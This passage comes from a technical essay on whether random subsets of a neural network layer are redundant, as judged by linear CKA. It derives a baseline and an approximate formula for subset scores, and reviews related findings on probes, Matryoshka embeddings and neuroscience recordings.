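This is odd, because a mixture of all the neurons can't miss a feature just because only a few neurons carry it. The way the probes were trained may explain this. All of them used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, which can suit some scales of input better than others. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, rescaled each feature before fitting their probes to medical language models, and found that random projections into few dimensions preserved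 most of the performance. Their networks and task were different, so this doesn't settle whether probe training was the cause here.

### Width and training

Redundancy decreased as the layer became narrower. Nanda and colleagues tested versions of ResNet50 trained with smaller penultimate layers. The smallest layer had eight neurons, and the network needed about 90% of them (seven or all eight) to come close to its full accuracy. Nanda and colleagues conclude that diffused redundancy appears only in layers that are wide enough.

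*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis, describes drawing 500 random chunks of neurons of each size from the last hidden layer of wide networks and silencing the rest of the layer without retraining. Above a critical size, a chunk had about the same test accuracy as a complete network trained at that width. The accuracy of a random subset therefore seems to depend more on how many neurons it has than on what fraction of the layer it is.

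Vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21k showed more redundancy than the same architectures trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, though the size of the difference depended on the downstream dataset. The type of adversarial training described above, which limits the total size of the change to an image, produced more redundancy than a type that limits the change to each pixel.

In the standard ResNet50, accuracy was lower overall for intermediate layers than for the penultimate layer, but it also levelled off well before the subset included all the neurons. Random subsets also did well on two harder datasets, ImageNet itself and Places365, a dataset of scenes.

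Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and DeCov, which penalizes covariance between neurons, had almost no effect on diffused redundancy. Nanda and colleagues trained nine more ResNet50s, with dropout at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8 or with DeCov. They expected more diffused redundancy because each part of the layer would have to work without the others, but the probe curves barely changed. They suggest that diffused redundancy may be inevitable in a wide enough layer.

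The DeCov result is hard to interpret, because one could also have predicted the opposite. If random subsets work because neurons are redundant, a penalty on covariance should make them work less well. The penalty had no effect, which is some reason to doubt that correlated neurons are the main explanation. Takeshita and colleagues reached a similar view about text embeddings.

### Matryoshka networks

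Nanda and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 trained with the Matryoshka method, which developers use to make shortened text embeddings work on their own. The method trained nested sets of neurons, starting with the first 8 and doubling in size up to all 2,048. Such training puts the redundancy in known places, so random neurons from the rest of the layer might have been of little use.

Random subsets of the Matryoshka layer were still useful, and probes on them improved quickly with subset size on most datasets. The designated first neurons had a clear advantage only when the subset was very small, and random subsets of ordinary networks soon matched them as subset size increased.

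By CKA, however, the Matryoshka network had much less diffused redundancy than the standard and adversarially trained networks on all four datasets, probably because its variance is unevenly distributed. In 2026, Takeshita and colleagues compared text encoders with and without Matryoshka training and found much higher variance in the first dimensions of the Matryoshka versions. If the same is true of the Matryoshka ResNet50, its dot products depend heavily on a few neurons that a small random subset will usually miss. Tripling neuron b in the toy layer lowered the score of {a} in this way, without changing what a probe could learn from {a}.

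The order of the dimensions matters when few of them remain. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) compared the first dimensions of three Matryoshka text encoders with a shuffled selection and with the last dimensions. It scored each set by how often a text's nearest neighbours belonged to the same category as the text. The first dimensions did better than both, and their advantage was largest when few dimensions were kept.

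*MIPIC* (Phung, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison of part and whole as a training objective. It adds a loss of 1 − CKA between the first d dimensions of a hidden layer and all of its dimensions, so training pushes up the score for a chosen subset. The rows of the activation matrices are tokens (words or pieces of words) from a text, not separate inputs. The method keeps only the most important tokens, and fewer of them for smaller d. Plain CKA tends to come out too high with so few rows.

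MIPIC helped most with few dimensions. On Banking77, which sorts customers' questions to a bank, a BERT model using 16 dimensions scored 54.7% with MIPIC and 46.4% with ordinary Matryoshka training. With all 768 dimensions, the scores were 89.5% and 88.4%. Training with MIPIC was much slower, at 2.9 steps per second instead of 7.6.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from CKA. When Phung and colleagues removed the component that contains the CKA loss, performance on a set of tweet classification tasks fell from 60.4 to 57.1 at 16 dimensions. But that component also trains the short version to rank tokens by importance the way the full one does. They judged the result by task performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher subset score causes better performance.

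### Which classes lose accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large losses in a few classes. Nanda and colleagues therefore measured how unevenly accuracy was spread across classes, using the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is 0 when every class has the same accuracy. As they dropped neurons, it rose on every dataset and for every model they tested. With very few neurons left, the probes assigned most images to a small number of classes.

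Once its overall accuracy had fallen somewhat, the Matryoshka network tended to have slightly more unequal accuracy across classes than the other networks. A subset that passes at a tolerance of 0.9 may therefore be nearly as good as the full layer for most classes and much worse for a few. DR can't distinguish this from a small loss in every class.

### Language models before and after

Nanda and colleagues describe Dalvi and colleagues as the closest earlier work, but the two studies tested different things. Dalvi and colleagues pooled the neurons of all 13 layers of each language model, 9,984 in total, and selected the useful ones. For some sentence-level tasks, as few as ten neurons kept 97% of the performance, while tasks that label every word needed 280 to 750. A few well-chosen neurons can do well even if most subsets of that size fail, so these results are not evidence for or against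 diffusion. For the sentence-level tasks, they had also trained the models on the task beforehand, which probably concentrated the relevant information.

Dalvi and colleagues did use CKA, but only between complete layers. Adjacent layers were very similar, apart from the last two.

Later studies have mostly repeated the half of the experiment that measured task performance. Vankadaru and colleagues trained probes to detect false answers from four language models, three of them specialised in medicine. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random false answer above a random correct one. In every model, a probe using 500 random neurons from one layer scored higher than a probe using the full layer. The scores were 0.807 against 0.769 for BioMistral-7B, and 0.859 against 0.815 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choosing neurons for their individual usefulness improved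 on random selection mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50 neurons, and made no difference by about 300.

A subset can't contain more information than its own layer, so the lower scores for full layers must come from the probes. A probe trained on more neurons has more weights and can fit noise more easily. This makes DR harder to interpret, because it divides by the full layer's accuracy. If the full-layer probe overfits, a subset can match its accuracy without containing everything useful in the layer. Vankadaru and colleagues also planned to use CKA, but to compare activation patterns when the neurons involved change, not to score a subset against its layer.

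How many dimensions one can remove from text embeddings depends on the encoder as well as the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* kept only the first dimensions of each embedding. Two large encoders lost very little classification performance when cut to eight dimensions, 0.2% of the original embedding size. An older encoder, E5-large, lost about 13 points when cut to 128 dimensions, an eighth of the original embedding size.

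In their 2025 study, Takeshita and colleagues tested removing random dimensions and removing the last dimensions, and found similar results. They also compared the order of search results before and after removal. With half of the dimensions removed, the rank correlation between the two orderings was above 0.8 for every encoder. Their 2026 study also uses the term "random truncation", but only to mean removing the last dimensions. It therefore tests one fixed subset of each size and is not evidence about random subsets in general.

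The most striking failure came from language models that generate text. The researchers removed half of the last hidden layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with the matching output weights, without retraining. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 72% to 71%. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it fell from 77% to less than 5%, and Llama's fell from 76% to about 1%. Small errors probably accumulate on GSM8K because a worked solution needs a long series of good predictions, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one.

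Removing parts of an image network's output without retraining can also lower its accuracy. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) tests how well networks trained to match images with captions can match photographs to class names, without a probe. Removing random directions from the embeddings usually lowered accuracy, severely in one version of CLIP, while removing the same number of directions identified as noise had no effect. One network, SigLIP2, improved slightly after random removal. These are directions in activation space, not individual neurons, but the results show that a network can have many dispensable dimensions and still depend on others.

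### The same curve in neuroscience

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) comes closest to repeating the CKA half of the experiment. Neuroscientists can record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain region, and Kang and colleagues studied how much this distorts comparisons between brains and models. As a test, they ran ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images and computed the CKA between a layer's full activations and a sample of them. They sampled by random projection, so each sampled "neuron" was a random mixture of the real ones.

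The score fell as the sample of neurons became smaller, and Kang and colleagues call it "completely misleading" for small samples. In their analysis, a small sample preserves only the principal components with the largest variance, while the others blend together and no longer match those of the full layer. Their theory predicts the score from the layer's eigenvalues, the number of inputs and the number of sampled neurons, and its predictions matched their simulations.

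Both groups plotted CKA against the number of neurons but drew nearly opposite conclusions. Nanda and colleagues take a quick rise towards 1 as a sign that the layer is redundant. Kang and colleagues treat any score below 1 as sampling error, because the sampled neurons come from the layer itself. They take a quick rise to mean that a few components account for most of the variance, which can happen whether or not the remaining components matter for a task.

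## The score a layer without redundancy would get

To choose between these two readings of the curve, we need to know what the curve would look like for a layer with no redundancy. We can derive this from the covariance form of linear CKA with elementary algebra. The same algebra gives an approximate formula for any other layer's curve, in which only one number depends on the layer.

### A floor above zero

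The subset score can't be zero, because its numerator includes the squared entries of the subset's own block of the covariance matrix. The score therefore can't fall below the norm of that block divided by the norm of the whole matrix.

Uncorrelated neurons sit exactly on this floor. Suppose all p neurons have variance 1 and every pair has covariance 0. The subset's k rows contain k ones and otherwise zeros, so the top of the fraction is k. The subset's block has norm √k and the whole matrix has norm √p. Dividing k by √k × √p gives:

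no-redundancy baseline = √(k/p)

In a layer without redundancy, a random 10% of the neurons scores 0.32, 20% scores 0.45, 50% scores 0.71 and 80% scores 0.89. "Without redundancy" here means that no neuron copies another and no weighted sum of neurons helps to predict a different one. Covariances can't rule out that some neurons are unnecessary for a particular task, or that a nonlinear formula could predict one neuron from others.

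The baseline affects how we should read two results from Nanda and colleagues. Their DR measure, computed with CKA at a tolerance of 0.9, is 0.19 for an uncorrelated layer, because a subset needs 81% of the neurons to score 0.9. In an uncorrelated layer with equal variances, every subset of a given size also gets the same score. The small differences they found between random draws, which they took as evidence that redundancy is diffused, are therefore what we would see with no redundancy. These small differences do suggest that no handful of neurons dominates the layer.

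### The curve from one number

Let T be the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix, and let D be the part of T that comes from the diagonal entries, which are the neurons' variances. The diagonal share is q = D/T. It is 1 when the neurons are uncorrelated and falls as the squared covariances between different neurons make up more of T.

Now draw k of the p neurons at random.

1. Each row of the matrix has a chance of k/p of being in the subset, so the top of the fraction is (k/p)T on average.
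2. The subset's own block keeps a diagonal entry if it keeps that one neuron, which has a chance of k/p. It keeps an off-diagonal entry only if it keeps both neurons, which has a chance of about (k/p)². The squared norm of the block is therefore about (k/p)D + (k/p)²(T − D) on average.
3. Dividing the first average by the square root of the second, and by the norm of the whole matrix, √T, makes T cancel.

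The result is:

subset score ≈ 1/√(1 + q(p/k − 1))

When q = 1, the score equals the baseline. When q is very small, the score is close to 1 even for small subsets. It falls short of 1 because sampling gives each neuron's variance more weight in the subset than it had in the layer. A random tenth of the neurons keeps about a tenth of the matrix's diagonal entries but only about a hundredth of the others.

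If all the neurons have the same variance, q is the participation ratio divided by p. For a random subset of 205 neurons from a layer of 2,048, as in ResNet50, the score is about 0.98 when the participation ratio is 10, 0.83 when it is 100, and 0.56 when it is 500, so the curve mostly reflects how few dimensions hold the variance.

The formula also gives the number of neurons needed for a given score. In a wide layer with equal variances, a score of 0.9 requires about four neurons per effective dimension, 0.95 about nine, and 0.99 about 49. These numbers hardly depend on the layer's width, so a layer twice as wide with the same participation ratio reaches 0.9 with roughly the same number of neurons. That is half the fraction of the layer, so its DR is higher.

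When the variances are equal, the square of the score is approximately the subset's participation ratio divided by the layer's, so a subset that scores 0.9 has about 81% as many effective dimensions as the layer. This agrees with a rule derived by Chun and colleagues, in which the reciprocal of a sample's participation ratio is approximately 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of neurons) + 1/(true participation ratio).

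### Where the approximation fails

The derivation divides one average by another, which only approximates the average score. The error is small when the norm of the subset's block varies little between draws, as it does for large subsets of neurons with similar variances.

Step 2 also treats the two neurons of a pair as independent draws, which is inaccurate when k is tiny. In the three-neuron layer with two copies of a and one b, q is 3/5, and the formula gives 0.67 for single neurons, while the true average is 0.745. Replacing (k/p)² with the exact chance of drawing both, k(k − 1)/(p(p − 1)), gives 0.745. For 205 neurons out of 2,048, the correction changes the score by only about 0.001.

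The formula is less accurate when a single neuron dominates. Suppose 2,048 neurons are uncorrelated, but one has 100 times the variance of each of the others. A random tenth of the neurons scores 0.92 if it includes that neuron and 0.13 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. The formula gives 0.32, which isn't close to the score of any such subset.

This layer also shows why q is safer than the participation ratio. Its participation ratio is about 383, because so much of the variance lies in one direction. If we divided that by p and used it as q, we would predict a score of 0.61. In general, q is the participation ratio divided by the effective number of neurons that carry the variance. That effective number is the square of the sum of the neurons' variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. A curve can therefore be low because the representation has many dimensions or because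 the variance is concentrated in a few neurons. The second may have happened in the Matryoshka network.

I don't think the curve reflects only dimensionality. It is high only if the directions with large variance are spread over many neurons, so in that limited sense Nanda and colleagues did measure diffusion. But they found that the variance is diffuse, and features that matter for a task may have little variance.

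Anyone with the layer's covariance matrix can compute q from two sums and get the curve without drawing subsets. Drawing a few subsets is then mainly a check for dominant neurons.

### Related formulas from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have studied the same effect in recordings of brain activity. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) lists it among the known biases of CKA. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derived a formula very close to the one above. When only one of the two representations is a sample, and its neurons all have the same variance, their formula multiplies the true CKA by:

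1/√(1 + (participation ratio − 1)/k)

For a participation ratio of 100 and 205 neurons, this formula gives 0.82 instead of 0.83. The values differ slightly because the formula treats the recorded neurons as a sample from an unlimited population. With this formula, all 2,048 neurons would score 0.98 against that population, while a complete layer always scores 1 against itself.

Their derivation also divides one average by another. In their simulations, the result accurately predicted the average score even without averaging over repeated trials, and often with few neurons and inputs. For neurons with unequal variances, they adjust the participation ratio in the same way as in q.

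The theory of Kang and colleagues is about random mixtures of neurons, not actual subsets. Repeating the ratio of averages for such mixtures gives a score of about 1/√(1 + (participation ratio + 1)/k). For a given k, this score depends only on the participation ratio, because mixing spreads every neuron's variance over the whole sample. For the layer with one dominant neuron, random mixtures would score about 0.59, while actual subsets average 0.21. The theory therefore fits the experiment by Nanda and colleagues only if the layer's variance is spread fairly evenly over its neurons.

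Unlike the simple formula, the theory predicts what happens to each principal component. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a representation that has one strong component and many weak, equal ones. If the strong component's variance exceeds a threshold, which depends on the ratio of inputs to sampled neurons, the sample has a component that points in nearly the same direction. Below the threshold, the strong component mixes with the weak ones and its direction is almost entirely lost. CKA gives the most weight to the components that survive, so a sample can lose most of a layer's components and still score close to 1.

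Losing the weaker components can also reverse a comparison between models. In a simulation with 200 inputs and 30 sampled neurons, Kang and colleagues compared two models with an artificial "brain". The first model shared the brain's three strongest components, and the second shared the next three. By a version of canonical correlation analysis, the second model was more similar to the brain overall, but the first was more similar once they sampled the neurons.

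### What the published scores imply

We can use the formula to estimate q from the scores Nanda and colleagues published. In the adversarially trained ResNet50, a random tenth of the layer scored above 0.9, which requires q to be below about 0.026. That corresponds to a participation ratio of at most about 53 in a layer of 2,048 neurons. Unequal variances would make the ratio even lower.

The similarity of about 0.8 between two random tenths of the neurons gives almost the same number, as expected if that similarity is roughly the square of the subset score. Setting 1/(1 + q(p/k − 1)) equal to 0.8 gives a q of 0.028 and a participation ratio of at most 57.

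In the standard ResNet50, two random fifths of the layer's neurons scored about 0.8, which gives a q of about 0.063 and a participation ratio of at most about 128. The gap between the two networks' CKA curves could therefore simply mean that adversarial training concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions or spreads it over more neurons, since either would lower q.

These scores are far above the baseline of 0.32 for a random tenth of the neurons, so the neurons within each layer are correlated. The estimates of q are rough, partly because the published scores are rounded and partly because plain CKA comes out too high when there are few inputs.

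### Neurons compared with themselves

Part of every subset score comes from comparing neurons with themselves. These self-comparisons make up a share q of the numerator on average, and all of it in an uncorrelated layer.

Two independent random picks, each a tenth of a 2,048-neuron layer, share about 20 neurons. If the layer's neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the score between the two picks is exactly the fraction of each pick's neurons that are shared, which is about 0.10, the square of 0.32.

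Disjoint subsets have no neurons in common, so their score has a true zero. The top of the fraction then contains only covariances between different neurons, which multiplies the score for two independent picks by about 1 − q. We can also compare a subset with the neurons left out of it, instead of with the whole layer. For subsets of 205 neurons from a layer of 2,048 with equal variances, the formulas give:

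| Participation ratio | Subset and whole layer | Two independent picks | Two disjoint picks | Subset and remaining neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 2,048 (uncorrelated) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Using disjoint subsets changes the scores a lot at the bottom of the table and almost not at all at the top. With enough inputs, a score clearly above zero between disjoint subsets shows that neurons in one are correlated with neurons in the other, whereas a subset score of 0.32 doesn't show this. But when a few dimensions hold most of the variance, disjoint subsets score nearly as high as overlapping ones, so removing the shared neurons doesn't remove the effect of low dimensionality.

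Chun and colleagues compared disjoint sets of electrodes within single regions of the visual cortex in two monkeys. They take the true similarity to be 1 because both sets sample the same region. The usual estimates were well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes. Because both sets are samples, the factor in Chun and colleagues' formula applies twice, which gives the square again. For two sets of 200 neurons from a representation with 300 equally strong dimensions, the formula gives a score of 0.40.

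Their corrected estimator is designed to return 1 in such cases. That is sensible for comparing brain regions, but it would defeat the purpose of a redundancy test, because random subsets of nearly any layer would then score about 1.

### Is low dimensionality a form of redundancy?

A defender of the test could accept all of this and reply that low dimensionality is what redundancy means. On this view, if 2,048 neurons have only about 50 effective dimensions, most of the neurons must be repeating information that others carry.

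The reply works only for predictability, one of the three senses of redundancy, and only if "dimensions" means rank. In a layer of rank 50, some set of 50 neurons predicts all the others exactly. No neuron has to copy another, since each can be a different mixture of the same 50 signals. The wide networks of Doimo and colleagues come close to this. They attribute the almost perfect reconstruction of a layer from random chunks of its neurons to the layer's low intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a possibly curved arrangement of points. They estimate this dimension at 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100, where chunks needed about 100 and 200 neurons respectively. Their evidence for predictability comes from the regression, not from a similarity score.

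A low participation ratio is much weaker evidence than a low rank. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for a participation ratio of k, the top k principal components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. The remaining variance can be spread over hundreds of dimensions, and in some layers it is much more than 20–30% of the total.

Suppose each of 2,048 neurons gets 30% of its variance from one shared signal, such as the overall contrast of the image, and 70% from a signal of its own. Any two neurons then have a correlation of 0.3. The participation ratio is only 11, and every random tenth of the layer scores 0.98. Despite this nearly perfect score, the best linear formula based on that tenth recovers only about 30% of the variance of each discarded neuron.

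If a layer instead consists of 205 uncorrelated neurons with equal variances, each present ten times, a random tenth of the layer scores only about 0.73, because the sample includes at least one copy of only about 65% of the original neurons. The layer made entirely of copies therefore scores much lower than the layer in which most of each neuron's variance is unique.

Low dimensionality doesn't show that neurons are unneeded either. Doimo and colleagues found that test error in their networks kept falling as chunks grew beyond the size needed to reconstruct the layer, which they attribute to averaging over independent noise. The standard ResNet50 seems to have at most about 128 effective dimensions on the datasets Nanda and colleagues used, but a probe on Flowers still needed four fifths of the neurons.

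The score can change even when the network's function doesn't. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider a layer with two features and add more and more copies of the first, dividing its outgoing weights equally among them. The next layer's input doesn't change, but the similarity between the original and expanded layers, measured by a close relative of CKA, falls and stays below 1.

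The same construction can raise a subset's score. Adding 200 copies of one neuron to a layer of 2,048 uncorrelated neurons with equal variances raises the score of a random tenth from 0.32 to about 0.82. That tenth still omits about nine tenths of the other 2,047 neurons.

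## What a high score says about information and function

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA measures how well simple linear readouts from two sets of neurons agree, on average over random tasks. A high subset score doesn't show that neurons copy one another or guarantee that the subset can predict the neurons outside it.

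### Agreement between linear readouts

A readout is a weighted sum of neurons that tries to follow a target. Let z be the target, a list with one value per input, and let w be the weights, so that the readout is Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise:

z′Xw/n − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term is large when the readout rises and falls with the target. The second penalises large weights, and the constant b sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = X′z/(nb), so each neuron's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target. The readout is then XX′z/(nb), where XX′ is the layer's Gram matrix. Likewise, the subset's readout is X_S X_S′z/(nb).

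The agreement between the two readouts is their dot product, which is proportional to z′X_S X_S′XX′z. If the target values z are random, with variance 1 and no correlation between inputs, averaging over them leaves only the sum of the diagonal entries of X_S X_S′XX′, which is the inner product of the two Gram matrices. Dividing this by the square root of each set's average agreement with itself, which is the norm of its Gram matrix, gives linear CKA.

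Because the score is an average, a subset can score high and still fail entirely on a particular task. For example, a layer might have ten neurons, nine of which are copies of the cat-or-dog neuron a and one of which is the outdoors-or-indoors neuron b. The subset {a} scores 0.99. If the target is outdoors or indoors, the layer's readout follows it perfectly, but the subset's readout is zero on every input.

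This failure hardly lowers the score because the layer's readout of b is weak. The layer's Gram matrix multiplies the cat-or-dog part of a target by 36 and the outdoors-or-indoors part by 4. The layer's average agreement with itself depends on the squares of these numbers, 1,296 and 16, so the outdoors-or-indoors distinction accounts for only 1.2% of it. The tasks with the strongest readouts dominate the score because CKA is a ratio of averages over tasks, rather than an average of each task's success rate.

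The random targets are also unlike most real tasks, because they give two nearly identical photographs unrelated values, whereas a real labelling would usually give them similar values. Harvey and colleagues suggest that anyone interested in a particular task could measure agreement on that task alone. They also define a worst-case version, the lowest agreement over all targets of a fixed size. For centred activations this is never above zero, because neither set can fit a target that is the same for every input. It is informative only when restricted to targets that the layer can fit, and even then {a} scores zero.

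The preference for large variance comes from the penalty on weights. If the penalty instead applies to the size of the readout, the same derivation gives a version of canonical correlation analysis, in which a low-variance feature counts as much as a high-variance one. Harvey and colleagues argue that penalising weights makes biological sense because strong synapses take a lot of resources to build and maintain. But a linear probe with little or no such penalty can multiply b by a large number, so low variance alone doesn't make a feature hard to read.

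### High scores with missing information

The subset {a} shows that a high score doesn't imply similar performance. But this example is artificial, and real layers might not keep useful information in such weak directions.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed principal components from the activations of BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer, starting with the smallest components. At each stage they used CKA to compare the remaining activations with the originals, and trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of sentences. They judged the size of any drop in CKA against the difference between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

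In the last layer, the change in CKA exceeded the difference between seeds only after 97% of the components were removed, which left about 23. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. The probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, although by CKA the reduced layer was still about as close to the original as the last layer of a BERT trained from a different seed.

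The difference between seeds may be a lenient standard, but Ding and colleagues set it separately for each measure, and two other measures detected the damage earlier than CKA, after about 55% and 85% of the components were removed. In a larger test, they applied 14 levels of deletion to ten copies of BERT and checked whether each measure ranked the results by their loss of probe accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA, against 0.86 and 0.87 for the other two. CKA therefore responds to lost components but tracks the loss of accuracy less closely than the other two measures.

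The experiment is relevant to subset scores because Kang and colleagues found that small samples of neurons also tend to preserve the strong components and lose the weak ones. Removing components still differs from removing neurons, since a random subset of 23 neurons would not preserve exactly the top 23 components.

The eigenvalue form of linear CKA explains why small components have so little effect on the score. If we delete some components and leave the others unchanged, the score is the square root of the remaining components' share of the sum of squared variances. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports removing the strongest components from artificial data in which component strengths fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. CKA fell to 0.273 without the strongest component and to 0.136 without the strongest two. If those strengths are standard deviations, the square-root rule predicts 0.28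 and 0.14. It also predicts that the strongest component alone would score 0.96 and the top two together 0.99, even though they hold only 61% and 76% of the variance.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced one component at a time with random noise of the same variance. They derived that this lowers CKA in proportion to the square of the component's variance, and their scores on five sets of monkey brain recordings matched the derivation.

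They also tested whether data can reach a high CKA without containing the information that mattered for a task. They started from random numbers, gradually adjusted them to raise their CKA with a recording, and checked along the way what a linear classifier could decode. One of the recordings came from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when the artificial data had a CKA near 1 with this recording, a classifier was much worse at identifying which of the two the monkey was attending to from the artificial data than from the recording.

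In other recordings a lower score was enough, and Cloos and colleagues conclude that no single threshold marks a good score. Their artificial data were not subsets of neurons, and they acknowledge that their results partly depend on the optimisation method. But when they replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variance along each component, the components appeared at nearly the same scores. So the distribution of variance seems to determine most of what a given score guarantees.

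### Low scores with all the information

Nanda and colleagues say high similarity is necessary for similar downstream performance. Subset {b} of the toy layer was a counterexample for one task, but their claim could be about performance across many tasks.

The ten-neuron layer is a counterexample to this reply. The subset {a, b} determines the layer exactly, since each of the ten neurons is a copy of a or b. Any weighted sum of the ten is also a weighted sum of these two, so an unpenalised linear probe on {a, b} can match any linear probe on the layer. Yet the score is only 0.78, the cosine between (1, 1) and (9, 1).

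| Subset | Score | Share of the layer's variance it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| {b} | 0.11 | 10% |
| {a} | 0.99 | 90% |
| {a, a} | 0.99 | 90% |
| {a, b} | 0.78 | 100% |
| Five copies of a, and b | 0.996 | 100% |

Adding b to {a} gives the subset all the layer's information but lowers the score by more than 0.2. A search for the highest-scoring pair of neurons would therefore return two copies of a. A subset that includes b needs at least five copies of a to score higher than {a} alone, because CKA is highest when a subset has features in the same proportions as the layer.

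A complete subset can score far below 0.78. Suppose a layer contains 1,000 copies of neuron a and one neuron b, which has 100 times the variance of a. The subset {a, b} determines every neuron in the layer but scores 0.11, while {a} scores 0.995.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. Nanda and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, but they define similarity differently. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar if they contain the same information about the input. By this definition, {a, b} is fully similar to the ten-neuron layer and {a} is not, even though {a} has the higher CKA score.

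Their proof therefore doesn't make a high CKA score sufficient, even one of 0.99. A score of exactly 1 would be sufficient, at least for the sampled inputs, because the subset's points would then match the layer's up to rotation, reflection and overall scale.

Noise can also make CKA low even when two representations share the same relevant information. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one has strong, irrelevant noise spread over many dimensions. Their CKA is at most about √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared part and n is the number of inputs. With ten shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, CKA is at most about 0.1.

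Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found the same separation between representation and function in two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Networks can have similar representations and compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. They also found an exception: networks that are robust to noise in their parameters must use task-specific representations. If pretrained classifiers were robust in this way, their representations would be more informative about their function, but this robustness would need separate evidence.

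CKA's symmetry is also a drawback when comparing a subset with its own layer. The layer always contains the subset, so the comparison only needs to show what the subset lacks. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), which studies how to remove the effects of particular training data, describes linear CKA as compressing the alignment and strength of features into one symmetric score. Its own method instead identifies which features of one group of networks are poorly represented in another, then repeats the comparison in the other direction. A subset's CKA score can't identify the missing features, even when one of them is important.

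### What a score near 1 guarantees

Yamins and Nayebi prove that a score close enough to 1 guarantees good linear prediction. If two Gram matrices nearly match after rescaling, some rotation and rescaling of one set of activations brings it close to the other. A linear regression can fit at least as well as that transformation, so it must explain most of the total variance.

They also prove that two networks can compute the same function and still have a low CKA. In their example, both networks use the same two features. One has M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other has the reverse. Each network's neurons predict the other's perfectly, but their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.22 when M is 9 and 0.02 when M is 100.

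"Close enough" can be extremely close. For a subset with score c, their inequality implies that the unexplained share of the layer's variance is at most:

√(2(1 − c) × rank / participation ratio)

The layer described earlier, with 2,048 neurons and a shared signal that supplies 30% of each neuron's variance, has a rank of 2,048 and a participation ratio of 11. For this layer, the inequality guarantees that a subset explains 90% of the variance only if the subset scores at least about 0.99997. A random tenth of the neurons scores 0.98, which is too low to guarantee that the subset explains any of the variance.

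A subset can predict nearly all of a layer's variance and still miss a particular feature. In the ten-neuron layer, {a} predicts 90% of the total variance and none of b. With 99 copies of a instead of nine, it predicts 99% and scores 0.99995, but b is still missing. If the missing feature has a small fraction t of the dominant feature's variance, the score is only about t²/2 below 1. A subset can therefore reach any score below 1 without b, provided b is weak enough.

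The share of explained variance has a milder form of the same problem, because it falls in proportion to t rather than t². A probe's accuracy need not depend on t at all. If b takes one value for every outdoor photograph and another for every indoor one, a probe can separate them perfectly, however small the difference between the values. So neither CKA nor the share of explained variance can bound how much accuracy a subset loses on a task that uses a low-variance feature.

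### Are the large components the ones that matter?

A defender of CKA could reply that these cases are contrived and that training gives large variance to the features a network needs. Good evidence supports part of this reply. When Nanda and colleagues trained probes on principal components, the highest-variance components were far more useful than the lowest-variance ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA matched corresponding layers across networks when other measures failed. Ding and colleagues think the smallest components often contain noise from the random starting weights, so a measure that treats all components equally can exaggerate unimportant differences.

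CKA also did well in another of their tests, on representations from different layers of BERT. Its rank correlations with differences in probe accuracy were 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks, slightly higher than those of the other two measures. CKA can therefore track differences between layers well even though it is a poor guide to the loss of small components.

Comparisons with behaviour also provide some evidence. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes that differences in behaviour should correspond to differences in representational similarity, and finds that CKA meets this standard better than regression does. Yamins and Nayebi dispute what this shows, because the comparison mixed trained networks with randomised ones. Training changes both behaviour and the large components, so a measure that detects the difference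 between trained and random networks will look informative about behaviour, even if it cannot distinguish two well-trained networks, or a layer from a subset containing most of its neurons.

*Dogs aren't Cars* shows why the defence is attractive and where it fails. When a set of images covers many categories, the differences between categories dominate CKA. Those differences are meaningful to an image classifier, but they don't help to tell dog breeds apart. When the researchers restricted the images to dogs, disagreements between the networks became visible.

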